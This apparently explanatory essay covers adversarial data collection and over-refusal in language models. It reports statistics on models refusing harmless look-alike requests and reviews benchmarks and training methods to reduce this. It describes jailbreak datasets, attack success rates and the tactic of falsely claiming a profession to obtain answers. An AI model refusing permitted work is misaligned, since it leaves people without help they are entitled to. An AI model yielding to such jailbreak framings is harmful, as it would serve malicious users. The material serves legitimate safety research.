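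The classifier now catches the hinted injury but still misses the explicit one. Most of the change came from the constant term, which also moves every harmless sentence closer to rejection. To catch the explicit injury, the classifier would need training examples of injuries, whether explicit or subtle, in the misleading wording that hides them.

Redwood's experiment fits this account but doesn't test it well, because the classifier hardly learned the borderline examples. A better experiment would pay one group of searchers for the lowest scores and another for the most serious injuries that still get past the classifier. The researchers would train one classifier on each group's examples, in equal numbers, and test both classifiers on new examples from both groups.

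### What more rounds add

Several groups have used this loop to collect data for language inference. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds. Workers saw a passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. Other workers checked each hypothesis that the model got wrong. The first round targeted BERT, and the later ones targeted the stronger RoBERTa. Each round's test set contained only confirmed mistakes by that round's model.

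The table shows BERT's accuracy on these test sets as its training data grew. Guessing would give about 33%. The 0% is by design, because the first test set consists of that model's errors.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| With round 1 added | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
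| With all three rounds added | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Training on examples from each round helped with similar mistakes, and examples from the second round also helped with mistakes from the first. Examples from the first two rounds helped little with the third, where BERT stayed near chance until it trained on examples from that round. The test is somewhat unfair to the earlier rounds, because the third test set contains only mistakes that RoBERTa still made after training on their examples. Even so, workers could still find plenty of mistakes after two rounds of training on known ones.

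Models may also have learned patterns specific to the attack data here. After training on all the rounds, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on the second test and 44.4% on the third. A version given only the hypotheses, without the passages, scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Much of RoBERTa's gain may have come from the workers' phrasing, as in the inference data that Román Jaimes tested.

Results were mixed on tests from outside the loop. Adding the three rounds of examples to RoBERTa's training data barely changed its accuracy on the two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI. On a set of stress tests, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and by about 4 to 5 points on antonyms. Nie and colleagues also list negation and word overlap among the tests that benefited, but accuracy hardly changed on negation and fell slightly on word overlap. The large gain on numerical reasoning fits the coverage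 explanation, since 38% of the sampled first-round examples and 32% of those from the second round depended on numbers or quantities.

Three rounds may be too few. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, which was feasible because they used only ten passages. They collected 11,000 hypotheses by each of three methods: workers wrote without a model, tried to fool a fixed model, or tried to fool a model retrained after every round. Experts separately wrote roughly 1,000 test hypotheses on the same passages, without trying to fool any model.

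For the first four rounds, training on ordinary examples gave the best accuracy on the experts' test. Accuracy then levelled off with those examples but kept rising with examples collected against the retrained model. After twenty rounds, the classifier trained on the latter reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the ordinary examples. Training on examples collected against the unchanging model gave a result between these two, and people scored 93.2%.

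This is the clearest evidence that the loop can reduce errors nobody has found yet, because the experts' hypotheses came from outside it. But those hypotheses concerned the same ten passages. On two collections with other passages, twenty rounds of the loop gave no measurable benefit. The classifiers from all three methods did about as well as one another and as the original model, which had trained on none of the new data. Each example from the loop also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

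Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found that training on questions written to fool a model can make a model worse at answering other questions. In a single round, they randomly assigned workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either normally or with a bonus for each question that fooled a model. Models trained on the trick questions usually did better on other collections of trick questions. But BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 collections of other questions after training on the ordinary ones. For example, it answered 56.4% of the questions in SQuAD, a standard collection, exactly right after training on the ordinary questions and 42.6% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

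The bonus led workers to write fewer questions about dates and people, probably because the model answered those well, and more that needed arithmetic. A training set built this way has few examples of what the current model already does well, so a new model trained on it has to learn those things from other data. Including the failed attempts helped. When Kaushik and colleagues chose trick questions at random, whether or not they had fooled the model, BERT's score on SQuAD rose to 51.9%, still below the result for ordinary questions. Adding ordinary data to the trick questions also narrowed the gap on several datasets.

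One round is a weak test of a method that depends on repetition. Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data worked better at first, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. They differ on later rounds, where the only evidence of a benefit comes from the ten passages the workers had practised on.

### Searching for kinds of error that nobody has found

When searchers stop finding mistakes, the classifier may have improved or the searchers may have run out of ideas, and we can't tell which from the number of mistakes they find. Dinan's workers were struggling by the third round, but just changing the format made the task easier again.

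A developer can better judge whether the training has worked by bringing in a second team that has never seen the collected examples and uses a different search method. That team attacks the versions of the classifier from before the first round and after the last, without knowing which is which. The developer should set the thresholds so that both versions have the same false-positive rate on ordinary inputs, because a classifier that just flags more of everything will also take longer to fool. If the second team needs much longer to break the later version, the training has probably also reduced errors that the first team never found. If only the first team needs longer, the classifier has mostly learned to catch the kinds of examples that team tends to find.

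The experiments above date from 2019 to 2022, and their classifiers were far smaller than today's large language models. Redwood's small classifier learned little from each mistake, and a larger model might learn more. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to make far fewer errors, but thought developers would still be in much the same position, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

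## Dangerous requests and harmless requests that resemble them

A chatbot is also a classifier, because it has to decide whether to answer or refuse each request. Requests can form opposite-label pairs too. "How do I shoot my brother in low light?" is a question about photography, but "How do I shoot my brother and get away with it?" is a threat. Over-refusal is when a language model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The opposite error, harmful compliance, is when the model helps with a harmful request.

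### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with answers. In such data, the word "shoot" may appear only in threats. Suppose a simple classifier gives each request the score

*ui* + *vw* + *k*,

where *i* is 1 if the intent is harmful and 0 otherwise, *w* is 1 if the word "shoot" appears and 0 otherwise, and *k* is a constant. It refuses if the score is positive. In the training data, *i* and *w* are both 1 in every harmful request and both 0 in every ordinary one, so *u* and *v* start equal and get identical updates. A harmful request scores 2*u* + *k* and an ordinary one scores *k*. The photography question has the word without the intent, so it scores *u* + *k*, exactly halfway between them. It stays halfway however many ordinary requests the developers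 add. Harmless requests that contain "shoot" would lower *v* without lowering *u*.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, study these cues in real models. A harmful training request might ask for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Training a model to refuse it links refusal to the fraud, but also to the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. A version of Llama 3 retrained to stop refusing refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests before safety training and 71% afterwards, even though the safety training also included harmless examples. When GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned requests to resemble the originals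 less, the safety-trained model refused 45% of them.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace the spread to the network's gradients. After one small training step on request *x* with refusal *y*, the change in the model's response to another request *x*′ is approximately

Δ log π(*y* | *x*′) ≈ −η *A*(*x*′) *K*(*x*′, *x*) *G*(*x*, *y*).

Here π is the probability the model gives to a response, η is the step size, *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output scores for *x*, and *A* converts changes in output scores into changes in log-probability. *K* is the product of the two requests' gradients with respect to the network's weights, so it is large when the same weights control both responses. Lu and colleagues applied the formula only to the first token of a response, which largely determines whether the model refuses. They estimated *K* for 25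 harmful requests, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. *K* between harmful requests and look-alikes stayed high throughout safety training, so each update that taught the model to refuse harmful requests also taught it to refuse look-alikes.

### Three tests of over-refusal

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) is a set of handwritten prompts, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The safe prompts are of ten types, such as words with two meanings ("kill a Python process") and violent verbs with harmless targets. The over-refusal score is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses. A model could get a good score by answering everything, so the unsafe prompts are used to check for this.

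Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench in 2024 by having a language model, Mixtral 8×7B, write prompts that seem harmful but are not. Other language models checked the results. OR-Bench has 80,000 such prompts in ten categories, and most researchers use a subset of 1,319 hard ones. OR-Bench also includes truly harmful prompts.

WildJailbreak, also from 2024, contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. WildJailbreak collected tactics from real conversations with chatbots and used them to rewrite plain requests. In the adversarial-benign part, the underlying request is harmless but is presented through a role play, a hypothetical scenario or instructions to adopt a persona. The score for this part is again the share of prompts refused. The score for the harmful part is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that get a harmful response.

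XSTest and OR-Bench mainly test dangerous words and topics, while WildJailbreak tests suspicious framing. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable because researchers identify refusals differently. Lu and Xue and their colleagues search for phrases such as "I cannot", while other researchers use a trained classifier.

### Separating look-alikes before teaching refusal

Lu and colleagues try to reduce *K* between harmful requests and look-alikes before the model learns to refuse anything. Their method, contrastive refinement, has three steps:

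1. They take the 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, an older collection of conversations.
2. They apply a contrastive loss to the two groups at a middle layer of the network, with more force on the pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay fixed.
3. The model then gets ordinary safety training on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 other harmful prompts with refusals.

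For comparison, they trained some models with only the third step, and others with the XSTest prompts added to that step as ordinary examples. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused in five collections, and the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

| Model and training | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Unsafe responses |
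|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety training only | 34 | 13 | 66 | 13 | 20 | 5 |
| With XSTest prompts as examples | 26 | 11 | 47 | 15 | 17 | 5 |
| With contrastive refinement | 7 | 4 | 29 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B, safety training only | 21 | 6 | 41 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| With XSTest prompts as examples | 16 | 4 | 41 | 13 | 15 | 9 |
| With contrastive refinement | 7 | 1 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

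Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the 250 XSTest prompts were also used in training, so the XSTest column is not a held-out test. The other four collections were not used in training, and refusals fell on all of them. The gain on OR-Bench is large for both models. Adding the XSTest prompts as examples without the contrastive step had no effect on OR-Bench for Llama, so the contrastive step accounts for the improvement there.

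The two groups in the contrastive step come from different collections, so the model could have learned to separate them by style. XSTest's own unsafe prompts help test this, since they resemble the safe ones in style and the contrastive step didn't use them. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusal rose during safety training for the unsafe prompts but stayed stable for the safe ones, a difference that style alone can't explain.

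The method also has drawbacks. When a language model compared the two larger models' answers after refinement with their answers after safety training alone, it chose the refined answers 46% of the time. Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, fell from 45% to 39%.

### Harmless examples made from the harmful ones

Xue and colleagues instead train on the cleaned requests themselves, paired with answers. Their 248 examples contain the same incidental wording as the harmful training data. They compare these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The table's first three columns of figures show the percentage of harmless requests the model refused, and the last shows the percentage of harmful requests it did not refuse.

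| Model and harmless data | Ordinary chat (Koala) | Harmless part of JailbreakBench | OR-Bench, hard | Harmful (HEx-PHI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before safety training | 5.0 | 10 | 16.8 | 84.6 |
| About 22,000 general examples | 57.2 | 96 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 248 matched examples | 21.1 | 56 | 59.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5, before safety training | 3.3 | 6 | 10.4 | 87.9 |
| About 22,000 general examples | 43.3 | 90 | 99.6 | 0.3 |
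| 248 matched examples | 15.0 | 75 | 51.6 | 3.6 |

The matched examples did far better despite being outnumbered almost 90 to one. The paper's figures show that these models refused at least as often as before safety training on every test, although the text says the matched examples brought refusals below that level. Both models still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

The Llama model trained on the general examples also did suspiciously badly, refusing 96% of school arithmetic problems. Lu and colleagues trained a Llama model on 20,000 examples from the same general collection, and it refused 41% of the hard OR-Bench prompts instead of nearly all of them. The two studies used different models and harmful data, but a gap this large suggests that Xue and colleagues' setup made general data look worse than it usually is.

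A comparison within their own method gives better evidence for matching. Llama refused 55% to 60% of ordinary chat requests when trained on rewrites of the cleaned requests that were less similar to the harmful originals, compared with 21% when trained on the close matches. Training on the close matches also raised compliance with the harmful requests in SorryBench from about 4% to 8%.

### Pairs within a single topic

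A broad topic can contain requests of both kinds. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They proceeded as follows:

1. A program generated harmful political requests. Qwen3-8B wrote its own refusals to them, under an instruction to refuse, and a classifier called WildGuard checked each one. This gave 32,405 examples.
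2. A generator turned harmful requests into harmless ones on the same subject. One pair asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and asks for a text condemning the agency as malicious.
3. Training made the refusals more probable. For harmless requests, it penalised any departure from the model's original output probabilities. Researchers call this self-distillation, because an earlier copy of the model acts as the teacher.

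Adding 4,986 harmless counterparts to the training data reduced refusals of the harmless requests in 1,539 test pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful requests also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model therefore answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones. These rates imply that it handled both requests correctly in 59% to 67% of pairs before the addition and in 84% to 88% after. Changing the random seed for training shifted the refusal rate by at most 6.5 points for harmless requests and 3.1 points for harmful ones. The improvement on harmless requests is too large to be explained by this variation, but part of the loss on harmful requests could be noise.

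The test pairs are only partly held out. They come from an earlier version of the same generator, with different subtopics, and the researchers had not fully checked for near-duplicates of the training requests. In both pairs shown in the paper, the harmless request is a question and the harmful one is a command. A model could do well on such pairs by learning to tell questions from commands. The generator should also produce harmless commands ("summarise the policy") and harmful questions.

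López-Ávila and colleagues also show that training on refusals without any harmless examples can make a model refuse many safe prompts. In their most extreme case, training on political refusals alone reduced unsafe responses on general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 2% to 74%. In a separate comparison, over-refusal was 15.2% when another model wrote the harmless training answers and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B wrote them itself.

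Another of their remedies was a set of 11,955 harmless requests with dangerous-looking wording, in 18 types. It reduced over-refusal on XSTest. The XSTest prompts were new, but their ten types, which range from double meanings to the privacy of fictional characters, were all among the 18.

### Harmless requests framed as jailbreaks

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) use look-alikes that are harmless but framed like jailbreaks. They sampled 5,000 harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, had the target model answer each one 64 times, and had three safety classifiers vote on every answer. They kept the prompts that succeeded sometimes but not always, which left 2,388 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then trained the model on the half that had succeeded most often, paired with its own safe answers. In a second version, they alternated these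 prompts with an equal number of the harmless look-alikes, called adversarial-benign prompts, paired with answers the model had given without refusing.

| Model and training | Attack success: WildJailbreak | Attack success: WildGuardMix | Harmless refused: WildJailbreak | Harmless refused: WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% |
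| Harmful and harmless | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3B, before | 20.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 21.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 1.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| Harmful and harmless | 3.4% | 1.8% | 66.2% | 72.5% |

When trained without harmless examples, both models learned to refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. Mixing in harmless examples partly corrected this, but both models still refused far more harmless requests than before the training.

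The WildJailbreak columns use new prompts from the collection that supplied the training data. WildGuardMix is a separate collection, though several of the same researchers built both. On WildGuardMix prompts, the mixed training reduced the 8B model's attack success rate by only 0.3 points and more than doubled the share of harmless jailbreak-like requests the model refused. Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed models stayed well below the original ones on all three safety tests, but that isn't true of the 8B model on WildGuardMix.

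Choosing the hardest jailbreaks also made over-refusal worse. The 8B model trained on them refused 49% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 30% when it trained on a random half of the eligible jailbreaks with the same kind of mixture. But attacks succeeded less often against the model trained on the hardest jailbreaks, 5.1% of the time compared with 7.9%.

### Rewarding a model for considering the harmful reading

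Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that this reasoning often just justifies a decision the model has already made. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore the dangerous reading of a request before giving a safe answer.

For harmful requests, a moderation program scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately, from 0 to 1. The reward for the reasoning is its score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its score. Each reward affects only its own part of the text. When Kim and Kumar applied the combined reward to the whole response, the reasoning became increasingly harmful and the answers to harmless requests became less helpful. For harmless requests, the model gets a reward for being helpful and not refusing.

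Half of the training requests were harmless, and about a tenth of those came from OR-Bench. The over-refusal test used new prompts from three other collections, XSTest, FalseReject, and Fortress. The harmless prompts in Fortress concern subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. The safety test used two automated jailbreak methods.

Kim and Kumar combine the share of attacks resisted, *a*, and the share of harmless requests answered, *b*, into

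√((*a*² + *b*²) / 2).

The model trained with competing rewards scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained on the same data with a reward only for the final result. This formula favors lopsided models. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, whereas the harmonic mean of *a* and *b* would be 0. Still, a score of 0.930 means neither share can be below 85%, while 0.892 would allow one as low as 77%. The comparison supports using competing rewards, but it can't show how much the OR-Bench prompts helped, because both models were trained on them.

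The tests judge only the final answer. A service that showed users the model's reasoning could reveal the harmful material that the answer withholds.

### New wording, new topics and new framing

A test can differ from the training data in the wording of familiar requests, the subject, or the way requests are disguised. The table lists the most independent test of each method.

| Method | Look-alikes in training | Separate test | What was probably new |
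|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive refinement | XSTest | CoCoNot, OR-Bench, OKTest, PHTest | Wording and many topics |
| Matched examples | Cleaned harmful requests | OR-Bench, JailbreakBench, Koala | Wording and many topics |
| Pairs within politics | Political requests | Pairs from an earlier generator | Wording and some subtopics |
| Mixed jailbreak data | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | Wording and perhaps some framings |
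| Competing rewards | OR-Bench | XSTest, Fortress, FalseReject | Wording and some topics |

None of the methods was tested on a kind of harmless framing deliberately left out of its training data. The gains from XSTest to OR-Bench show that training carries over between collections of dangerous-sounding questions, but not that a model trained this way will answer a harmless question inside an elaborate role play. Lu and colleagues could check this by running their models on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. A stricter experiment would leave one tactic, such as personas, out of both the harmful and harmless training data and test on that tactic alone.

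*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate guard that stores what it learns in a memory instead of being retrained. Each entry describes an attack strategy, the conditions for blocking a request, and similar requests that the guard should allow. For example, an entry on using persuasive stories to get details of weapons also allows discussion of defensive safety measures. The guard looks up relevant entries before deciding. On AgentHarm, a test of models that use tools, it refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, compared with 28% to 85% for earlier guards.

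When the memory came from one type of attack and the test from another, the guard kept 87% to 88% of its performance. But this probably shows transfer to new framings only for harmful requests. On HarmBench, where Choi and colleagues wrote the harmless requests themselves, guards with fixed rules refused nearly the same share of them under all six attacks. That suggests the harmless requests were not put into each attack's framing.

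### Filters outside the model

Separate guards also need harmless examples. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) collected 18,109 harmful and 17,466 harmless requests for *BingoGuard*, a classifier that screens both requests and responses. GPT-4o wrote some of the harmless ones around words such as "kill", as in a programmer killing a stuck process.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in 2025, screen what users send to Claude models and what the models write back. A "constitution" lists both permitted content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model uses these lists to write training examples of both kinds, and other programs translate the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic also trained the classifiers on harmless requests written by contractors.

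An early version resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. The improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in a sample of Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

These rates measure the inconvenience to an average user, but they barely reflect how a filter treats look-alikes, which are rare in ordinary traffic. If one request in 1,000 were a harmless look-alike, a filter that refused half of them and nothing else would have a refusal rate of 0.05%. It could refuse a chemistry teacher every day with almost no effect on the average.

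### When the label depends on who is asking

All of these methods assume that each request has a correct label. Lu and colleagues use "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" as an example of a harmful prompt, but a manager might ask it about dismissing staff. López-Ávila and colleagues count as harmful a request for an argument that Pakistan's army should disband, though a student preparing for a debate might need one.

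Part of the dispute concerns policy. López-Ávila and colleagues say the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information is a choice for each deployment, not an objective fact. A civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need to draw it in different places. Yin and colleagues note that the same response may be labelled safe in one dataset and unsafe in another. Merging such datasets produces inconsistent labels, as does merging film fights that two teams labelled differently.

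Even under a clear policy, some requests are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A locked-out tenant and a burglar can both ask how to open a particular lock. If their wording is identical, more training pairs can't teach a classifier to tell them apart.

When a request is ambiguous, people disagree about whether to risk answering a dangerous request or refusing a harmless one. Some think a model should answer when most people who ask have good reasons and the information is easy to find. Others think even a few malicious users can justify refusal if the answer could help them cause a disaster. The first argument is strong for questions about locks and the second for questions about dangerous pathogens, so a single rule for all ambiguous requests would be wrong for some of them.

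More context can distinguish some of these users. An operator can tell the model that it is serving a hospital pharmacy, or verify a customer's profession before giving access. A user's own claim is weaker evidence, because anyone can type "I am a locksmith". If developers trained a model to answer whenever that sentence appeared, people could get answers by lying about their profession, and jailbreaks already use invented personas.

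A model can also give a partial answer. It might tell the person at the door to call the landlord or a locksmith, and explain how locks work in general without giving instructions for that particular lock. *BingoGuard* supports such distinctions by rating responses on five levels, from safe to the most severe, so that each platform can choose how much to allow. Changing the threshold of a classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" would not achieve this, because Yin and colleagues found that the probability such classifiers give to "unsafe" is only weakly related to the severity of the response.

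## Measuring and setting error rates when real cases are rare

Look-alikes are uncommon, so a filter's errors on them barely affect its refusal rate on all traffic. Real cases can be rarer still, and then even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms.

### The alarm arithmetic

Suppose a service screens 10 million clips, 10 of which show a real assault. Its classifier catches 99% of real cases and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises about 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of real cases caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

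*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million. Overall accuracy is useless here because a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.9999% accurate, compared with 99.9% for the classifier.

Suppose training cuts the false-positive rate on look-alikes by 90% and changes nothing else. The benefit depends on how many of the 10,000 false alarms came from look-alikes.

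| Share of false alarms from look-alikes | False alarms after training | Alarms per real case caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | about 100 |
| 80% | 2,800 | about 280 |
| 50% | 5,500 | about 560 |
| 10% | 9,100 | about 920 |

At 30 seconds per alarm, a reviewer needs 83 hours to check 10,000 alarms and 23 hours to check 2,800. That is a large saving, but most alarms in every row are still false. Before paying for look-alikes, a developer should have someone sort a few hundred false alarms by cause to find out which row applies.

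The same training might also lower the share of real cases caught from 99% to 90%. The service would then miss about one assault in every 10 million clips, up from 0.1. Reviewers would notice the drop in false alarms on the first day, but the extra misses could go unnoticed for a long time.

Baltimore's city schools get many false alarms from their walk-through Evolv weapon scanners. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% of them, or 4,200, trigger an alert. Nearly all the alerts come from items such as laptops and drink containers. The schools reported that the scanners detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. These figures don't show how many weapons, if any, got through.

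### Scoring pairs instead of single items

Test sets need look-alikes as much as training sets do. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts make small edits to existing test examples, usually ones that change the correct label. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The researchers built such sets for ten language datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on some of them than on the original tests. The researchers also counted how often a model got every example in a set right.

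An opposite-label pair counts as correct only if the classifier labels both members correctly. A classifier that is right on 90% of the items in 100 pairs makes 20 errors across the 200 items. It gets 80 pairs right if those errors fall in 20 different pairs, and 90 if they fall together in 10. So 90% accuracy on single items can mean anything from 80% to 90% on pairs.

With look-alikes, the result will usually be near the lower end. A classifier that can't tell an assault from its rehearsal gives both the same label, so it gets exactly one of them right. It would get both wrong only if it swapped the labels. Tossing a coin for each item would get both items right in 25% of the pairs.

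A low pair score can also come from a badly placed threshold. To check, a tester can measure the share of pairs in which the real case got the higher score, regardless of the threshold. If that share is 98% and the pair score is 60%, the classifier detects the difference and the threshold needs to change. If the share is near 50%, the classifier doesn't detect the difference, and changing the threshold won't help.

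### A test with whole kinds left out

A test should also show whether the classifier can handle differences, places and sources absent from its training data. Suppose a gun detector's training look-alikes are phones and umbrellas, filmed in 20 schools. The test could have four parts, each made of pairs in which the same person holds a replica gun and a harmless object in the same way.

| Harmless objects | Schools and cameras | What a poor score would suggest |
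|---|---|---|
| Phones and umbrellas, new clips | Same as in training | The detector memorised its training clips |
| Phones and umbrellas | New | It depends on familiar rooms or cameras |
| Clarinets and crumpled bags | Same as in training | Training did not carry over to new objects |
| Clarinets and crumpled bags | New | Either or both of the last two problems |

A different team should film the clips from new schools, because one team's habits can make all its clips alike. The developers should repeat the experiment with other objects left out and report the worst result as well as the average, since an average over ten objects can hide complete failure on one. They should also set the threshold before they look at the test data.

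These four parts contain far too many guns and look-alikes to predict the number of alarms in a school. To estimate that, the developers need to count false alarms per camera per day in several weeks of unedited footage from new schools.

### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a case is real, *C*_FP the cost of a false alarm and *C*_FN the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_FP, because it is a mistake only if the case is harmless. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pC*_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

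*pC*_FN > (1 − *p*)*C*_FP,

which is the same as

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

Showing an image to a reviewer and sending police require different thresholds. Suppose that missing a gun does 1,000,000 units of harm, sending armed police to a harmless student does 10,000, and showing a harmless image to a reviewer does 1. A reviewer should then see every image with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of showing a gun, but police should go only if the probability after the review is above about 1%. Someone who puts the harm of the police visit at 100,000 would wait for about 9%.

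Redwood's injury classifier could use a threshold of about 0.2% because a wrong rejection only meant generating another sentence. The formula also gives each false alarm the same weight no matter how many there are. This is doubtful when there are thousands, because reviewers who have dismissed 999 false alarms may dismiss the real one too, as Rosen feared with video-game streams.

### Why a pool rich in look-alikes distorts probabilities

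The threshold formula works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases given a probability of 90% are real. A classifier trained on a pool with many look-alikes learns probabilities that fit that pool.

Suppose half the pool is real assaults and half is look-alikes, and a certain score occurs in 50% of the assaults and 5% of the look-alikes. Then 10 of every 11 clips in the pool with that score are real, and the classifier learns to report 91%. The service's 10 million clips contain 10 assaults and, say, 10,000 look-alikes. If one in 100,000 of the remaining clips also gets that score, it will occur in 5 assaults, 500 look-alikes and 100 other clips. The true probability that a clip with that score is an assault is therefore 5/605, or 0.8%.

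The textbook correction for a changed base rate multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the odds of a real case in use and divides by the odds of one in the pool. Here that gives 10 × 0.000001, a probability of one in 100,000, which is about 800 times too low. The correction fails because it treats every harmless clip in the service as a look-alike, when only one in 1,000 is.

A better way is to recalibrate on a random sample of actual traffic, to which the developer adds known real cases and extra look-alikes. Each group gets a weight equal to its share of the traffic divided by its share of the sample. The developer then fits a curve that turns the classifier's score *s* into a new probability, such as

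1 / (1 + e^(−(*As* + *B*))),

by choosing the numbers *A* and *B* that give the lowest weighted cross-entropy. As long as *A* is positive, the ranking of the clips stays the same. The weight on real cases still depends on an estimate of the base rate, and if that estimate is ten times too high, small probabilities will be about ten times too high as well.

### What a record without misses can prove

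False-positive rates are easy to measure because harmless cases are plentiful. Miss rates are much harder. If a classifier misses a share *m* of real cases, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The largest *m* that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *m* the logarithm of 1 − *m* is about −*m*, so *m* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 real cases without a miss, the miss rate could still be 1%. After 10, the exact limit is 26%. The service in the example would have to screen about 300 million clips to collect 300 assaults, and someone would have to identify every assault among those clips, including the ones the classifier missed.

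Staged cases only partly make up for the shortage of real ones. The classifier may miss real cases at a different rate than staged ones, and 300 clips cut from ten performances are closer to ten independent cases than to 300.

The Camas School District in Washington state has used the gun detection software ZeroEyes for three years. District leaders told FOX 13 Seattle that only toy and prop guns had triggered it, including during a school play (*AI software designed by Navy SEALs aims to spot guns before shots are fired*). This shows that the software responds to gun-shaped objects. If no real gun appeared on camera in those years, *n* is zero, and the record sets no limit on the miss rate for real guns.

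### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been eating Doritos, as he and three other students waited for a lift after football practice at Kenwood High School. Police drew their guns and handcuffed and searched the students, but found no weapon.

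The times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025). The report of the monitors' approval comes from The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon*.

| Time | What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software flagged Allen, and Omnilert's own monitors approved the alert | Errors by the classifier and its first reviewers |
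| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison cancelled the alert | Nothing |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct | She acted on a cancelled alert |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, expecting a person with a weapon | The responding police were acting on a false report |

The classifier's mistake should have ended at 7:06. The state's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the picture on her phone. Viewing an alert this way can make it easy to miss a cancellation that arrives as another text. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training twice a year. As a further safeguard,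 the system could replace the picture with the word "cancelled" for anyone who opens it later.

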